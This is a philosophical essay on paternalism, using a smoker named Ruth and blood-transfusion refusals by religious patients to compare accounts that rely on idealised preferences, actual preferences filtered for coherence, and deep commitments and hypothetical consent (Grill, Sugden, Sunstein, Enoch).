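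Harsanyi's test case is drug addiction. If an addict considers the facts carefully, decides to quit and shows that he means it, for example by seeking medical help, his informed preference is to quit, even if he seldom resists the urge. If he considers them just as carefully and decides to carry on, his informed preference is to carry on. Harsanyi also excludes spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's, or those that people talk themselves into because they seem sophisticated. Ruth's informed preference depends on what she would conclude after facing the true risk. Her New Year resolution is some evidence of that, and since she made it while underestimating the danger, learning the true risk ought to strengthen it.

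In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a process in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, vividly and at the right moments. Nobody coaxes her or tells her what to value. The available information is whatever the science and public evidence of her day support, so she needn't know everything. Vividness matters because a person can know a fact without being moved by it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of someone who knows at twenty that she will be in great fear of dying from lung cancer at sixty, but finds sixty too far away to worry about.

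Under Brandt's procedure, Ruth would have to picture the hospital ward each time she reached for a cigarette, day after day. If her desire to smoke faded, it would count as irrational. But nicotine might keep the desire alive anyway. The desire would then be rational by Brandt's definition, which seems wrong for an addiction.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagines a person advised by a version of herself who is fully and vividly informed about her and her circumstances, and who makes no errors of thought or of reasoning about means. On his view, the actual person's good is what this adviser would want her to want, which may differ from what the adviser would want for herself. In *Moral Realism*, also from 1986, Railton describes a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, though milk would make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

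Railton's change solves the puzzle about the after-dinner cigarette. A Ruth with perfect self-control might smoke one a day and wouldn't need nicotine gum. But if she were advising the actual Ruth, she would know that Ruth can't stop at one, so she would want Ruth to want the gum.

### Whether anyone could judge as the ideal self

An adviser who knows everything relevant must know what each life open to Ruth would be like for her. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could know all this. Reading a description of a life is not enough to appreciate it. Living the lives one after another doesn't work either, because what some lives are like depends on not having known others. Sobel gives the example of an Amish life, which would feel different to someone who remembered living in other ways. Even if the adviser forgot each life before starting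 the next and recovered all the memories at the end, a memory recovered alongside hundreds of others might not still convey what the life was like.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that what someone can appreciate depends on her character. A person able to appreciate every life that Ruth might lead would no longer have Ruth's character, so it is unclear why Ruth should care what that person wants for her. Sobel suggests that the adviser might regard Ruth's limited life as most people regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Ruth would be better off dead.

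These objections apply most strongly to a theory of a person's whole good. Ruth's friends don't need to consider every life she could lead to know that she underestimates the risk of cancer. They can correct that one mistake and see what she then prefers. But the answer is only provisional, because Ruth might decide to quit when she learned the true risk, then change her mind when she learned how long the cravings last.

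It is also hard to say when even a partial correction is complete. Many motorcyclists who ride without helmets know that this is dangerous, but supporters of helmet laws say they don't really appreciate the danger. Conly observes that there is no neutral account of being informed, and uses this against people who want a sharp line between soft and hard paternalism. The point counts equally against defending a helmet law by appeal to what informed riders would want. If a rider knows the figures and still prefers the wind in his hair, his critics can always say that he doesn't appreciate the danger enough.

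### Why better conditions should confer authority

Even if an ideal Ruth could exist, the actual Ruth might ask why she should listen to her. David Enoch presses this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People consult a working watch rather than a stopped one because there is a fact about the time and the working watch is more likely to show it. If Ruth's good were likewise a fact independent of her preferences, it would make sense to consult a well-informed Ruth. But on a theory that makes her idealised preferences the source of her good, there is no independent fact for her to get right. Enoch accepts that relying on actual preferences gives embarrassing results, but thinks that adding ideal conditions just to avoid those results is ad hoc.

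*Brandt's Instrumentalism* draws a similar contrast within Brandt's theory. Surviving cognitive psychotherapy might be what makes a desire rational, or it might only reveal that the desire was rational already. If it only reveals this, the standard for rationality comes from something other than the person's preferences.

Sobel defends idealisation in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), although he had attacked full-information theories fifteen years earlier. He argues that what matters is a person's attitude to an option as it really is, and that someone who misunderstands the option has an attitude to something else. Conly's man wants a sports drink, but his glass contains antifreeze. Telling him so directs his preferences at what is in the glass, without assuming that antifreeze is bad for him regardless of what he wants.

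This is a good reply to Enoch, but it supports only part of Thaler and Sunstein's ideal. Ruth understands better what she is choosing if she pays attention, has the relevant information and adds up her cigarettes, but more self-control wouldn't improve her understanding. When she gave in after three weeks, she may have known exactly what the cigarette would be like and how it might harm her. If her resolution has more authority than her craving, the reason can't be that she misunderstood the cigarette. A better reason would be that she still ranked quitting above smoking when she lit it.

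### Sugden and Sunstein on whose judgement counts

The central question in Sugden's 2016 paper is whether people actually hold such judgements against their own behaviour. On one reading of "as judged by themselves", they do. Thaler once put out a bowl of cashews before a dinner party, saw that his guests were spoiling their appetites, and took the bowl to the kitchen. The guests thanked him at once. Sugden agrees that they wanted this outcome, since they seem to have been eating against their own better judgement.

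On the other reading, the relevant judgement is the one a person would make if she were free of error, whether or not she has ever made it. Sugden's example is Bill, who has eaten fatty food for years and believes he eats sensibly. Thaler and Sunstein say that people like him may benefit from a nudge, because they get no warning before a heart attack. Perhaps Bill should have known better, but he doesn't call his diet an error, and Thaler has written that he and Sunstein only want to reduce "what people would themselves call errors".

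Sugden also criticizes *Nudge*'s discussion of obesity. Thaler and Sunstein describe the health risks and infer that so many overweight people cannot all be choosing the right diet, but they do not identify any faulty reasoning behind those choices. Sugden calls this argument "straightforwardly paternalistic" because Thaler and Sunstein start from what is good for people and infer that people have made a mistake.

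Sugden then imagines a questionnaire for a cafeteria customer who is seriously overweight, knows the dietary advice and usually chooses the cake. She might answer that she always resolves not to have it but can't resist. She might equally say that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her, that she will eat better in a few years, that her thin grandparents died young, or that experts keep changing their minds. Most of these answers contain some familiar bias, but she admits a failure only in the first, and he guesses that few people would give that answer. Even a customer who breaks her resolutions may say that she doesn't believe in being obsessive about them. Sugden concludes that advocates of nudging should admit to paternalism and defend it directly.

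Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied by sorting nudges into three kinds. In one kind, people have clear preferences beforehand. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna means to join her university's pension plan but never gets round to it, and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. In another kind, people have a self-control problem and know it. Ted could not stop smoking until graphic pictures on the packets put him off. Sunstein thinks such people are common. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70% agreed, though only 15% strongly.

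In the remaining cases, the nudge itself produces the preference. Mary is equally content with a cheap health plan or an expensive one, whichever is the default. Sunstein concedes that the test does not settle which default to choose, and that officials must ask more directly what would make her life go better. The test still rules out a default she would dislike.

Sunstein also denied that he and Thaler had meant the test to rebut the charge of paternalism. He wrote that they embrace a mild paternalism about means and use the test to constrain it. He compared a nudge to a GPS device, which finds the best route to a destination the driver has chosen.

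Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, accepts the cases in which people have a clear prior preference, but not Sunstein's treatment of the preferences that nudges produce. One of Sunstein's examples is Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he stands to lose by refusing, and is happy with the decision. Sugden supposes that, shortly before surgery, Thomas reads a website that stresses the risks and wishes he had refused. Thomas's judgement depends on how the choice is framed, so it can't show which frame the doctor should have used. To choose between his two judgements, Sunstein has to rely on what Thomas would prefer if he made no errors, and Sugden sees no psychological basis for assuming that such a preference exists.

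Sugden also criticized the survey because it covered any issue of self-control, however small, in any part of life, and because the question began by saying that many people believe they have one, which is itself a nudge. He preferred to look at how many people use devices to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out for a fixed period, and users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or only one in 900. Over a year that is 156,000 lockings, or nearly 6% of users if nobody pressed the button twice, so the figure is weak evidence that acknowledged problems are rare.

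Sugden's answer on GPS was better. He wrote that the concept of paternalism loses any useful meaning if it includes hiring a mechanic or buying a road atlas. A GPS also differs from Conly's bans because a driver asks for its directions and can ignore them.

### When an unacknowledged mistake is enough

Sugden is right about the wording of the test. Bill does not judge that he would be better off eating less fat, and calling that judgement his own makes the policy sound more consensual than it is. But this doesn't show that a person must acknowledge a mistake before it can justify stopping him, and Sugden never says that it does. Conly's man with the antifreeze denies that he is making a mistake, and almost everyone would still stop him.

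His case is like that of the man on Mill's bridge. Bystanders can see his mistake and tell what he would prefer without knowing how he weighs pleasure against health. Trans fats are similar, because diners lose nothing they want by giving them up. The argument about obesity is different because it rests on inferring the error from the outcome, and people who know all about cake may still differ over how much health they would give up for it.

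In 2022, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about two-thirds of American adults who smoked wanted to quit, and about half had tried in the past year. Many smokers therefore acknowledge a conflict between what they do and what they want. But a smoker who wants to quit may not want the government to make her quit, and about a third of smokers did not report wanting to quit at all.

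Ruth's own preferences support a good deal of intervention. Officials can correct her estimate of the risk, put vivid pictures on the packet and offer her gum, and her broken resolution gives them some reason to make cigarettes harder to get. But suppose these measures work and she cuts down to the one cigarette after dinner. She knows what it may do to her, she has no trouble stopping there, and she doesn't regret it. A ban would take that cigarette away too, and officials could no longer defend the ban to her by pointing to an error.

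## The view that only preferences the person already has may overrule a choice

An idealised preference is one that Ruth, the smoker her friends want to help, would have if she knew more, noticed more or resisted temptation better. Grill thinks this makes it a poor guide to respecting her as she is. She could always learn more facts and draw more inferences, and any of them might change her preferences a great deal. Even if she knew all the facts and drew all the inferences, her preferences might still conflict, and her knowledge wouldn't settle which should give way. Grill therefore starts with the preferences she has now and discards as few as he can.

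For Grill, respect concerns a person's will and care concerns her well-being. Respecting a choice or preference means seeing some reason to satisfy it, or at least not to interfere with it. He complains that many writers assume, openly or not, that only one thing deserves respect. For Sugden and Feinberg, that thing is choice. Others respect a choice when it is sound and informed preferences when it isn't.

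Grill's own answer to "respect for what?" is choices, actual preferences and true preferences. He illustrates respect for choices with his case of the two hummus wraps. Actual preferences deserve respect, he argues, because a person's plans, hopes and regrets make her who she is, and a hope that rests on a mistake is still her hope. They deserve it whether they come from principle or gut feeling. True preferences are the actual preferences that are informed and coherent, in a sense Grill defines. They deserve even more respect because any halfway rational person aspires to be informed and coherent.

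### Weighing everything the person prefers

Grill measures the intensity of a preference by what a person would sacrifice for it. Suppose someone would pay $5 to eat her slice of cake and $7 to keep it, and she can't do both. Grill subtracts one figure from the other and gets a preference for keeping the cake, with an intensity of $2. He would do the same with every preference that an intervention affects. Asking whether she wants the intervention isn't enough, because someone with false beliefs may not see how her preferences relate to one another.

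An officer can use this method to justify stopping the man on Mill's bridge without asking what he would want if he knew about the planks. Suppose the man's preference for crossing here has an intensity of 5, his preference for being left alone 10, and his preference for staying out of the river 100. The last preference outweighs the other two combined by 85, so stopping him is justified. A man with an extreme ideal of self-reliance might care far more about being left alone, but few people are like that.

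Grill says the same holds even if the man walks on after the officer has warned him. This is doubtful, and it goes well beyond what Feinberg would allow. If the man believes the warning and still walks on, either he is acting against his own judgement or something matters to him more than the officer supposed.

Adding up preferences also risks counting some twice. In another of Grill's examples, a diner orders a salad for her health and for the sake of animals, although she prefers the experience of eating steak. If a friend had to order for her, Grill thinks the right dish might depend on whether he was acting as her proxy or treating her to dinner. But she had presumably already taken the taste of steak into account when she chose the salad. Similarly, the man on the bridge has plans for next week, and those plans are part of why he wants to stay alive. If the officer adds each plan to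 the man's wish to survive, the total depends on how many plans the officer lists.

### Filtering out what the world cannot satisfy

In a harder case, a man believes that crossing an unsafe bridge is the only way to save his family from ruin, but nothing he could do on the other side would save them. Suppose his preference for saving them has an intensity of 100, and his preference for surviving, including everything that depends on his survival, has an intensity of 60. His actual preferences then favour letting him cross, by a margin of 40. Yet he is as mistaken as Mill's walker, and Grill thinks it would be callous to stand by.

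Grill solves this by leaving out the preference for saving the family, because it can't be satisfied. That leaves the man's preference for survival, at 60, which favours stopping him. This approach doesn't require imagining what he would want if he were better informed.

The filter relies on a simple idea of coherence. A person's preferences are coherent if they are jointly satisfiable, meaning that things could be exactly as she prefers them to be. Someone who prefers fog to rain, sun to fog and rain to sun on her morning walk has incoherent preferences, because whichever of the three she gets, she prefers another.

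It must actually be possible to satisfy the preferences, whatever the person believes. Oedipus prefers marrying Jocasta to marrying any other woman, and he prefers marrying any other woman to marrying his mother. He believes he can satisfy both preferences, but they conflict because Jocasta is his mother, whether or not he ever finds out. This is all Grill means by calling preferences informed, and it is not very demanding. A woman who stays indoors to avoid an imaginary storm can have a true preference for staying in, since nothing prevents her from doing so. But a patient's preference for being cured by a remedy that doesn't work can't be a true one.

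Only preferences that the intervention would affect have to fit together. The officer can ignore how the man on the bridge wants the next election to go, unless the man's vote would decide it. But preferences about which options are available also count. Grill (2014) argues in *Expanding the Nudge* that respecting them may require removing options as well as rearranging them. So if Ruth would rather the corner shop didn't sell cigarettes, that preference bears on whether to ban them.

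When preferences conflict, Grill removes some of them with as little loss as possible, where the loss depends on both how many are removed and how intense they are. Someone who wants a dog, but wants even more to travel often, loses the preference for a dog. Her preference for the best dog food is removed too but doesn't add to the loss, because she only had it on the assumption that she would own a dog. Grill doesn't say how to weigh number against intensity. If one preference of intensity 10 conflicts with four of intensity 2 each, removing the four loses less total intensity but more preferences.

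Filtering and weighing can lead to different decisions even when both favor the same option. In the cake case, filtering removes the woman's $5 preference for eating and leaves her $7 preference for keeping intact, whereas weighing reduced it to $2. Suppose she has picked up her fork, and respect for her choice to eat is worth $4 on the same scale. Her host should let her eat if he weighs her preferences, since $2 is less than $4, but he has reason enough to take the plate away if he filters them, since $7 is more.

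Risk makes the filter harder to apply. Ruth prefers smoking to not smoking, and she prefers not getting cancer to getting it. Many smokers never get cancer, so both preferences could be satisfied, and they pass the filter. Grill can still find a conflict, because he also counts preferences about risks. If Ruth would rather quit than smoke at the risk she actually runs, she is like Oedipus, because whenever she smokes, she smokes at that risk.

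But Ruth underestimates her risk and may never have considered the true one. Grill allows that people have preferences, like beliefs, that they aren't thinking about. If Ruth has always refused gambles with much better odds, it is fair to say that she already has a preference against this one. If the only way to find out is to tell her the true risk and see what she decides, her answer may be a new preference, which looks much like the idealised preferences Grill wanted to avoid. His view therefore differs least from full-information theories in cases like hers, where someone misjudges a risk she has never thought hard about.

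The difference is real in other cases. Sobel points out that people's actual wants can fail to lead them to what would benefit them, as when someone would love pineapple but doesn't know it. Grill's filter can only remove preferences, so it can't add one for pineapple. That would be a serious gap in a theory of well-being, but it is much less serious in a theory of when to overrule people, since hardly anyone thinks that a person's undiscovered liking for pineapple would justify making her eat it.

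### Dropping the preferences that fit in least

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff also works with preferences that people already have, but he has a different rule for when they conflict. On his integrity account, the preferences to drop are the ones least integrated with the rest. A preference might be well integrated if many of the person's other preferences support it or would have no purpose without it.

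Suppose that late one evening Ruth would pay $20 for a cigarette but only $10 to keep her resolution to quit. If nothing else is at stake, Grill's rule drops the resolution because it is weaker. But the integrity account drops the craving if the resolution fits with her wishes to climb hills at sixty, save money and stop lying to her doctor, while the craving fits with little else she wants. Grill might reach the same result by adding up the intensities of the preferences that support the resolution, but on the integrity account it doesn't matter how much she would pay for the cigarette.

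Neither rule prescribes what Ruth should value. In *Old wine in new casks*, Grüne-Yanoff complained that libertarian paternalists such as Thaler and Sunstein rely on ideas of welfare that don't respect how subjective and varied people's values are. Grüne-Yanoff (2022) later argued in *What preferences for behavioral welfare economics?* that economists who want to set some attitudes aside as errors need more than a notion of preferences as dispositions. This applies to Ruth because her craving and her resolution both dispose her to act.

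Favouring well-integrated preferences has its own bias towards settled and consistent ones. Sugden's desire for a cold, sweet drink on a hot day is poorly integrated, since he normally dislikes sweet drinks, but he would object if someone took the drink away for that reason. A new enthusiasm or a religious conversion may also fit badly with everything a person wanted before.

One way to soften this bias is to look at patterns of choice. Justice Everywhere's *Which Option is Best for Me?* discusses Emmett, who values healthy eating but has trouble with self-control. It proposes that he should choose over time in a way that expresses this value, which allows an occasional unhealthy meal. The proposal covers only self-control problems that people acknowledge, but it is sensible within those limits. It would let Ruth smoke a single cigarette after dinner if that was the pattern she wanted.

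### The unconscious Jehovah's Witness

Grill tests his view on the case of an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs surgery that is unlikely to go well without a blood transfusion. When he wrote in 2015, the church prohibited standard transfusions but allowed some blood components.

In his view, a Jehovah's Witness makes a choice about transfusions by signing a form or carrying a card that refuses them, not just by belonging to the church. Her actual preferences are harder to establish, since doctors have to infer them. They may assume that she prefers not to have the blood, unless they have evidence otherwise. She may have signed the card under pressure, or changed her mind since. She will usually also want to recover and to remain among her fellow believers.

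She might even want both to refuse blood at every opportunity and to receive it through no fault of her own. Grill thinks that this pair of preferences also deserves respect, though it is difficult to detect. A Witness could hold both because, according to *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment*, Witnesses don't regard a transfusion given against a person's will as a sin on her part. A doctor who overruled such a patient would satisfy both preferences, but one who mistook an ordinary refusal for this kind would be doing what his patient had asked him not to do.

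Grill observes that many Witnesses expect to live through Armageddon and then forever in a paradise on Earth, and that they naturally prefer this to the alternatives. His most controversial step is to hold that this isn't a true preference, because the world can't satisfy it. Suppose her preference for paradise has an intensity of 70, her preference for remaining among her fellow believers 25, and her preference for recovery 60. Her actual preferences count against the transfusion by 95 to 60. Once the filter removes the hope of paradise, her remaining preferences favor the transfusion by 60 to 25. Grill concludes that doctors have some reason to give her the blood, even against her choice.

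He doesn't say that they should do so all things considered, and the law has generally not allowed it for competent adults. Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) describes the case of Bernice Brooks, a Witness who had made clear that she wouldn't accept blood. A court appointed a conservator, who consented for her, and doctors gave her the transfusion. In 1965, the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the authorisation. Its decision became an important statement of the principle that doctors can't override such a refusal merely because they think the treatment would save the patient's life.

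Grill also describes the opposite case, in which a Witness under severe stress consents to a transfusion that isn't urgent, then loses consciousness but will soon wake. He hopes that most readers will be somewhat inclined to wait, even if she may then refuse and be worse off. Courts may not share that inclination. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* speculates that a Witness would find it easier to have her consent to a life-saving transfusion respected than her refusal, although consent is not what she would endorse on reflection. If so, Grill's requirement that the person actually have the preferences used to overrule her gives believers some protection against people who accept whichever answer they like.

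Jehovah's Witnesses have since changed their doctrine. In *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, a press release of 18 September 2026, they announced that accepting red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person is now a matter of individual conscience. They still refuse transfusions of whole blood. So doctors can no longer infer from a woman's membership alone that she would refuse red cells.

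The change also gives Grill's theory a test that doesn't depend on whether the religion is true. Imagine a Witness who lost consciousness on 17 September with a card in her pocket refusing red cells. She may have refused them only because her church rejected them, and she doesn't know that it no longer does. Her refusal is easy to satisfy, so the information condition doesn't exclude it, and it may have been stronger than her wish to recover. Grill remarks in a note that minimal loss may have to leave out derived preferences, which people have only because of their beliefs and their other preferences. With that amendment, her refusal no longer counts and her wish to recover takes priority. This seems right in her case, but another woman with the same card may have refused because of her own reading of scripture, which the church's change doesn't affect.

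### Whether the filter brings in an outside standard

A Witness could complain that Grill promises to use only her own preferences, then throws out the most important one because he doesn't share her faith. Part of this complaint applies to any theory that corrects mistakes. Such a theory has to rely on facts the person doesn't accept, though it still judges her choice by her own values. The officer at the bridge, for example, relies on a fact that the walker doesn't accept.

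An officer can show the walker that the planks are rotten, but a doctor has no comparable way to show a Witness that there will be no paradise. If public hospitals filtered preferences as Grill does, they would have to rule on theology. They would also treat religions unequally, because the filter would most affect believers who make the plainest predictions. Grill notes that the Witnesses' faith makes claims about actual history and the future, while many others deal mostly in interpretation and metaphysical speculation.

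Defending the belief as rational doesn't help. The bioethicists Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argue that informed consent should rest on rational beliefs and that Witnesses' refusals are irrational. In reply, Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, examines the Witnesses' scriptural and theological reasons and denies that their beliefs are irrational. But Grill's filter doesn't depend on whether a belief is rational. Oedipus's preferences conflicted even though he had no reason to suspect that Jocasta was his mother.

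The Witness could better reply that Grill has misdescribed what she wants. The press release bases the refusal of whole blood on a biblical command to "abstain from blood" and on the sacredness of blood, and doesn't mention a reward. If she wants above all to obey that command as she understands it, her preference can be satisfied whether or not paradise ever comes, and a transfusion would frustrate it. The desperate man on the bridge may likewise prefer dying in the attempt to standing by while his family is ruined. If so, telling him that the attempt must fail might not change his mind, and the filter doesn't remove this preference either. The result therefore depends on how one describes the preference, and the person herself is usually the best authority on that.

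*Wish to die trying to live* discusses a real patient, Sudiksha, who understood what her doctors told her but did not believe that she would die. It argues that doctors cannot ethically treat someone as unable to decide because of a belief she has chosen or refused to accept. Grill can agree, since his filter is not a test of her ability to decide. He would still discount a preference for being cured if no cure was possible. Doctors who followed him would then have to ask what else she wanted. The article's title suggests that she wanted to die trying to live, and he would not discount that preference.

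### Whether intensity is the right weight

How much a person would sacrifice for something is a natural measure of how much she wants it, but it also depends on how much she has. A poor woman who would pay $7 to keep her cake may want it more than a rich one who would pay $70. Differences in wealth matter less when one compares a single person's preferences, as Grill does. But the measure is still a problem there, because cravings and panics can, for an hour, make people ready to sacrifice almost anything.

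Lasting preferences can mislead too. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will fail. She presumably also wants a happy marriage. Since she can't have both, minimal loss keeps her preference for him and drops her preference for a happy marriage if the first is more intense. Perhaps that is correct, and her friends should let her marry him. But the intensity of her love probably depends a good deal on her belief that they would be happy, so Grill should discount it in the same way as the refusal on the Witness's card.

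Grill weighs preferences only by their intensity, but he thinks choices deserve more respect the more central they are to a person's life plan or life story. He doesn't explain why the two should be measured differently. Enoch, who also discusses transfusion cases, instead bases a commitment's authority on its depth.

### Whether the three parts give guidance

Grill doubts that any principle settles how to balance choices, actual preferences and true preferences, and he says that guiding action isn't his main purpose. But he says a strong set of actual preferences can outweigh weak true ones.

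Grill does not say how much more a true preference should count, and in the earlier examples the verdict depends on the multiplier. If a true preference counts double, the desperate man's wish to survive counts 120 against 100 for saving his family, which favours stopping him. The Witness's wish to recover counts 120 against 95, which favours the transfusion. If a true preference counts only one and a half times, both wishes fall to 90, and one should let the man cross and withhold the blood.

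Many people would stop the man but respect the Witness's card. On these figures, the choices themselves must explain the difference, since her preferences support interference slightly more than his do. If respect for the man's hurried step onto the bridge is worth 10, and respect for a signed refusal that expresses a lifelong faith is worth 30, one should stop him and withhold the blood from her. Grill's remark about centrality supports giving her choice more weight. His theory can therefore make sense of the common judgement, but someone who judged the cases differently could make the theory fit equally well by choosing other numbers.

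Grill gives firmer advice about preventing such conflicts. When a person's choice, actual preferences and true preferences diverge, nobody can respect all three, so he recommends helping to align them in advance, through education or by changing the circumstances in which people choose. Since September 2026, a surgeon can do something similar by asking a Witness, before the anaesthetic, whether she has heard about the new rule and which components she would accept.

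## The view that deep commitments may overrule a passing choice

Grill measures the strength of a preference by what a person would sacrifice for it. By that measure, a patient with a terror of needles may oppose a blood transfusion as strongly as a devout believer whose religion forbids it. Most people would still find it worse to override the believer's refusal. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, agrees, because the believer's refusal expresses a deep commitment and the frightened patient's does not. On this view, a preference gets its authority from its place in the person's life, so a strong but passing desire may have very little authority.

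### Desires about desires

The usual explanation of depth comes from two American philosophers, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug but struggles against the craving because he doesn't want it to move him, while another is glad to want the drug. When the first addict gives in, he acts on a desire he does not identify with. Dworkin built an account of autonomy on the same idea in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He held that an autonomous person can reflect on her desires and either accept them or try to change them in light of her higher-order desires and values.

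A single smoker can resemble both addicts. Suppose Ruth wants a cigarette at eleven in the morning and wishes she didn't, but is happy to want one after dinner. Even if the two cravings are equally strong, a friend who goes by her higher-order desires has a reason to hide the packet in the morning but not in the evening.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Ruth's craving has no authority until a second-order desire endorses it, that desire seems to need endorsement from a third-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment can end the series. He compared it to checking a sum. Someone who is sure of the answer can stop checking without being arbitrary, since she believes that more checks would give the same result.

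Enoch doubts that this reply does everything Frankfurt needs. It is also unclear how the reply applies to an unconscious person, who may have a standing commitment but isn't deciding anything. Enoch thinks he can leave the dispute open. Frankfurt wanted to explain freedom and responsibility, whereas Enoch only wants to distinguish deep attitudes from shallow ones, and harmony between a person's desires at different levels helps him do that.

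Harmony can't be the only mark of depth, though, because a higher-order desire can be shallow too. A remark at lunch may embarrass someone into wishing she didn't want cake, and the wish may be gone by evening. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, mentions that deep commitments are also fairly stable, give structure to a person's life and express what she finds important. With these marks added, the theory looks much like Grüne-Yanoff's integrity account and shares its bias towards settled people.

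### Consent that nobody gave

Enoch arrives at the idea of depth through a puzzle about consent. An unconscious patient in an emergency room needs blood. She hasn't consented to a transfusion, but she surely would have if she had been awake, and this seems to help make the transfusion permissible. An officer who holds back a walker at an unsafe bridge can offer a similar justification, because the walker would have agreed, or changed his plans, if he had known about the danger. Both arguments rely on hypothetical consent, consent that a person has not given but would give under specified conditions.

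One objection is that consent is a power, which has an effect only when someone uses it. A man who takes his neighbour's car can't defend himself by saying that the neighbour would have agreed if asked in a good mood. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does nothing for a thirsty person. In stating the objection, he adapts a remark about hypothetical contracts by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and says that such consent is "no consent at all" rather than a pale form of the real thing.

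Another objection is that hypothetical consent does no work even if it is relevant. Enoch calls this the transitivity argument. Applied to the unconscious patient, it runs:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her love for her family.
3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
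4. So the transfusion is permissible because of those underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the argument up to line 4 but denies that line 5 follows. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If all of them would have had the same effect on an organism, then the substance's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have consented because she feared death, enjoyed life, obeyed doctors blindly or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all these cases, and only when the patient would have consented, then the permission depends on her consent rather than on any one of her reasons.

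Whether this reply works depends on the conditions. "If she had been awake" and "if he had known about the planks" work well, since the walker's reasons for turning back don't matter. "If he had been rational" works less well, because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what there is good reason to do. The same problem may also affect the idealised preferences of full-information theories. Her agreement adds less to the justification as the ideal conditions come closer to "if she saw what was good for her".

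Enoch answers the objection about hypothetical water with a test from his earlier work on idealisation. He asks what purpose the real thing serves and whether the hypothetical version can serve it too. Water quenches thirst, and hypothetical water can't quench it at all. Consent may serve more than one purpose, and it can matter without making a wrong act permissible. For example, someone who thinks boxing is wrong can still think it worse to punch a man who never agreed to fight.

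### The five patients

Enoch asks what consent is for by comparing five patients who need blood. In his example, the Christian Scientists object to transfusions for religious reasons.

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Enoch's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses because of her faith | Unsure, but worse than for the conscious anxious patient |
| Conscious anxious patient | Refuses because he fears needles | Unsure |
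| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse because of her faith | Unsure, but worse than for the other unconscious patients |
| Unconscious anxious patient | Would refuse because he fears needles | Permissible |
| Unconscious patient (control) | Would happily consent | Permissible |

The puzzle is why the anxious patients differ from the Christian Scientists. What they would say if awake can't explain the difference, since all four patients refuse or would refuse. Rationality can't explain it either, because the difference would remain even if being perfectly rational would rid the anxious patient of his fear and the Christian Scientist of her faith.

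Later approval looks more promising, but Enoch thinks the two cases would differ even if the patients didn't react as we might expect. One can easily imagine the anxious patient waking up grateful and the Christian Scientist distressed. But her religion might forbid her to accept blood without regarding it as bad to have received it, so she might wake up content, and he might be horrified to learn what the doctors had done. Enoch adds that hiding the transfusion from him would be much less troubling than hiding it from her.

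He explains the difference between the two cases by how deep each preference runs. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood, wants to keep wanting this, and thinks of her faith as part of who she is. The anxious patient may see his fear as something he is stuck with, and may wish that his enjoyment of life would outweigh it. So giving her blood is an assault on her self in a way that giving it to him is not. This also explains why it matters so much when the anxious patient loses consciousness. The main problem with treating him was having to hold him down, which is no longer necessary. When she loses consciousness, at least one main problem remains, because treating her is still an assault on her self.

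Enoch admits that he hasn't ruled out every other explanation. One possibility is that people give religious reasons special respect. A fair test would be to consider an atheist who refuses blood because of an equally wholehearted nonreligious commitment. If people would hesitate just as much over her case, and many probably would, the depth of the commitment is the better explanation.

The appeal to depth seems to revive the transitivity argument. The doctor wasn't supposed to care why a patient would consent, yet it now matters a great deal whether she would refuse from faith or from fear. Enoch answers that the doctor needs to know only that the commitment is deep, so a Jehovah's Witness's refusal would count in the same way. The doctor's reason is respect for the patient's autonomy, even though her own reason for refusing is the teachings of Christian Science. Enoch is tempted to say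 that he no longer cares who wins the argument if critics insist that deep commitments provide all of the justification and hypothetical consent provides none.

Hypothetical consent and deep commitment sometimes conflict. Enoch considers a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is as committed as anyone but would give in and ask for blood if he were about to die. If he is unconscious, his hypothetical consent favours the transfusion and his deep commitment opposes it. Enoch has no clear verdict, and suggests that both count. If the man is awake and asks for blood, Enoch thinks the doctors clearly should give it to him. This is a clear case of a passing choice conflicting with a deep commitment, and the choice prevails. That may be because the man has good reasons to live, because his faith is mistaken, or because the decision is his.

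### Having the final say

Enoch's own example of a decision that belongs to someone is whether to salt his food. His daughter, worried about his health, sometimes won't pass him the salt at dinner. He tells her that he understands the risk, that it is his body, and that he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments involves salt.

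Enoch concludes that autonomy covers two values, which he calls non-alienation and sovereignty. Non-alienation means that a person's life goes according to her deep commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the final say. He later credited Daniel Brudney and John Lantos with drawing much the same distinction in a 2011 article on patients' choices. The two values can conflict. In another of his examples, Enoch has promised himself to keep to a diet for the sake of his health, his family and his work, and is about to give in to a fancy dessert when his son takes it away. This brings Enoch's life closer to his deep commitments but denies him the final say.

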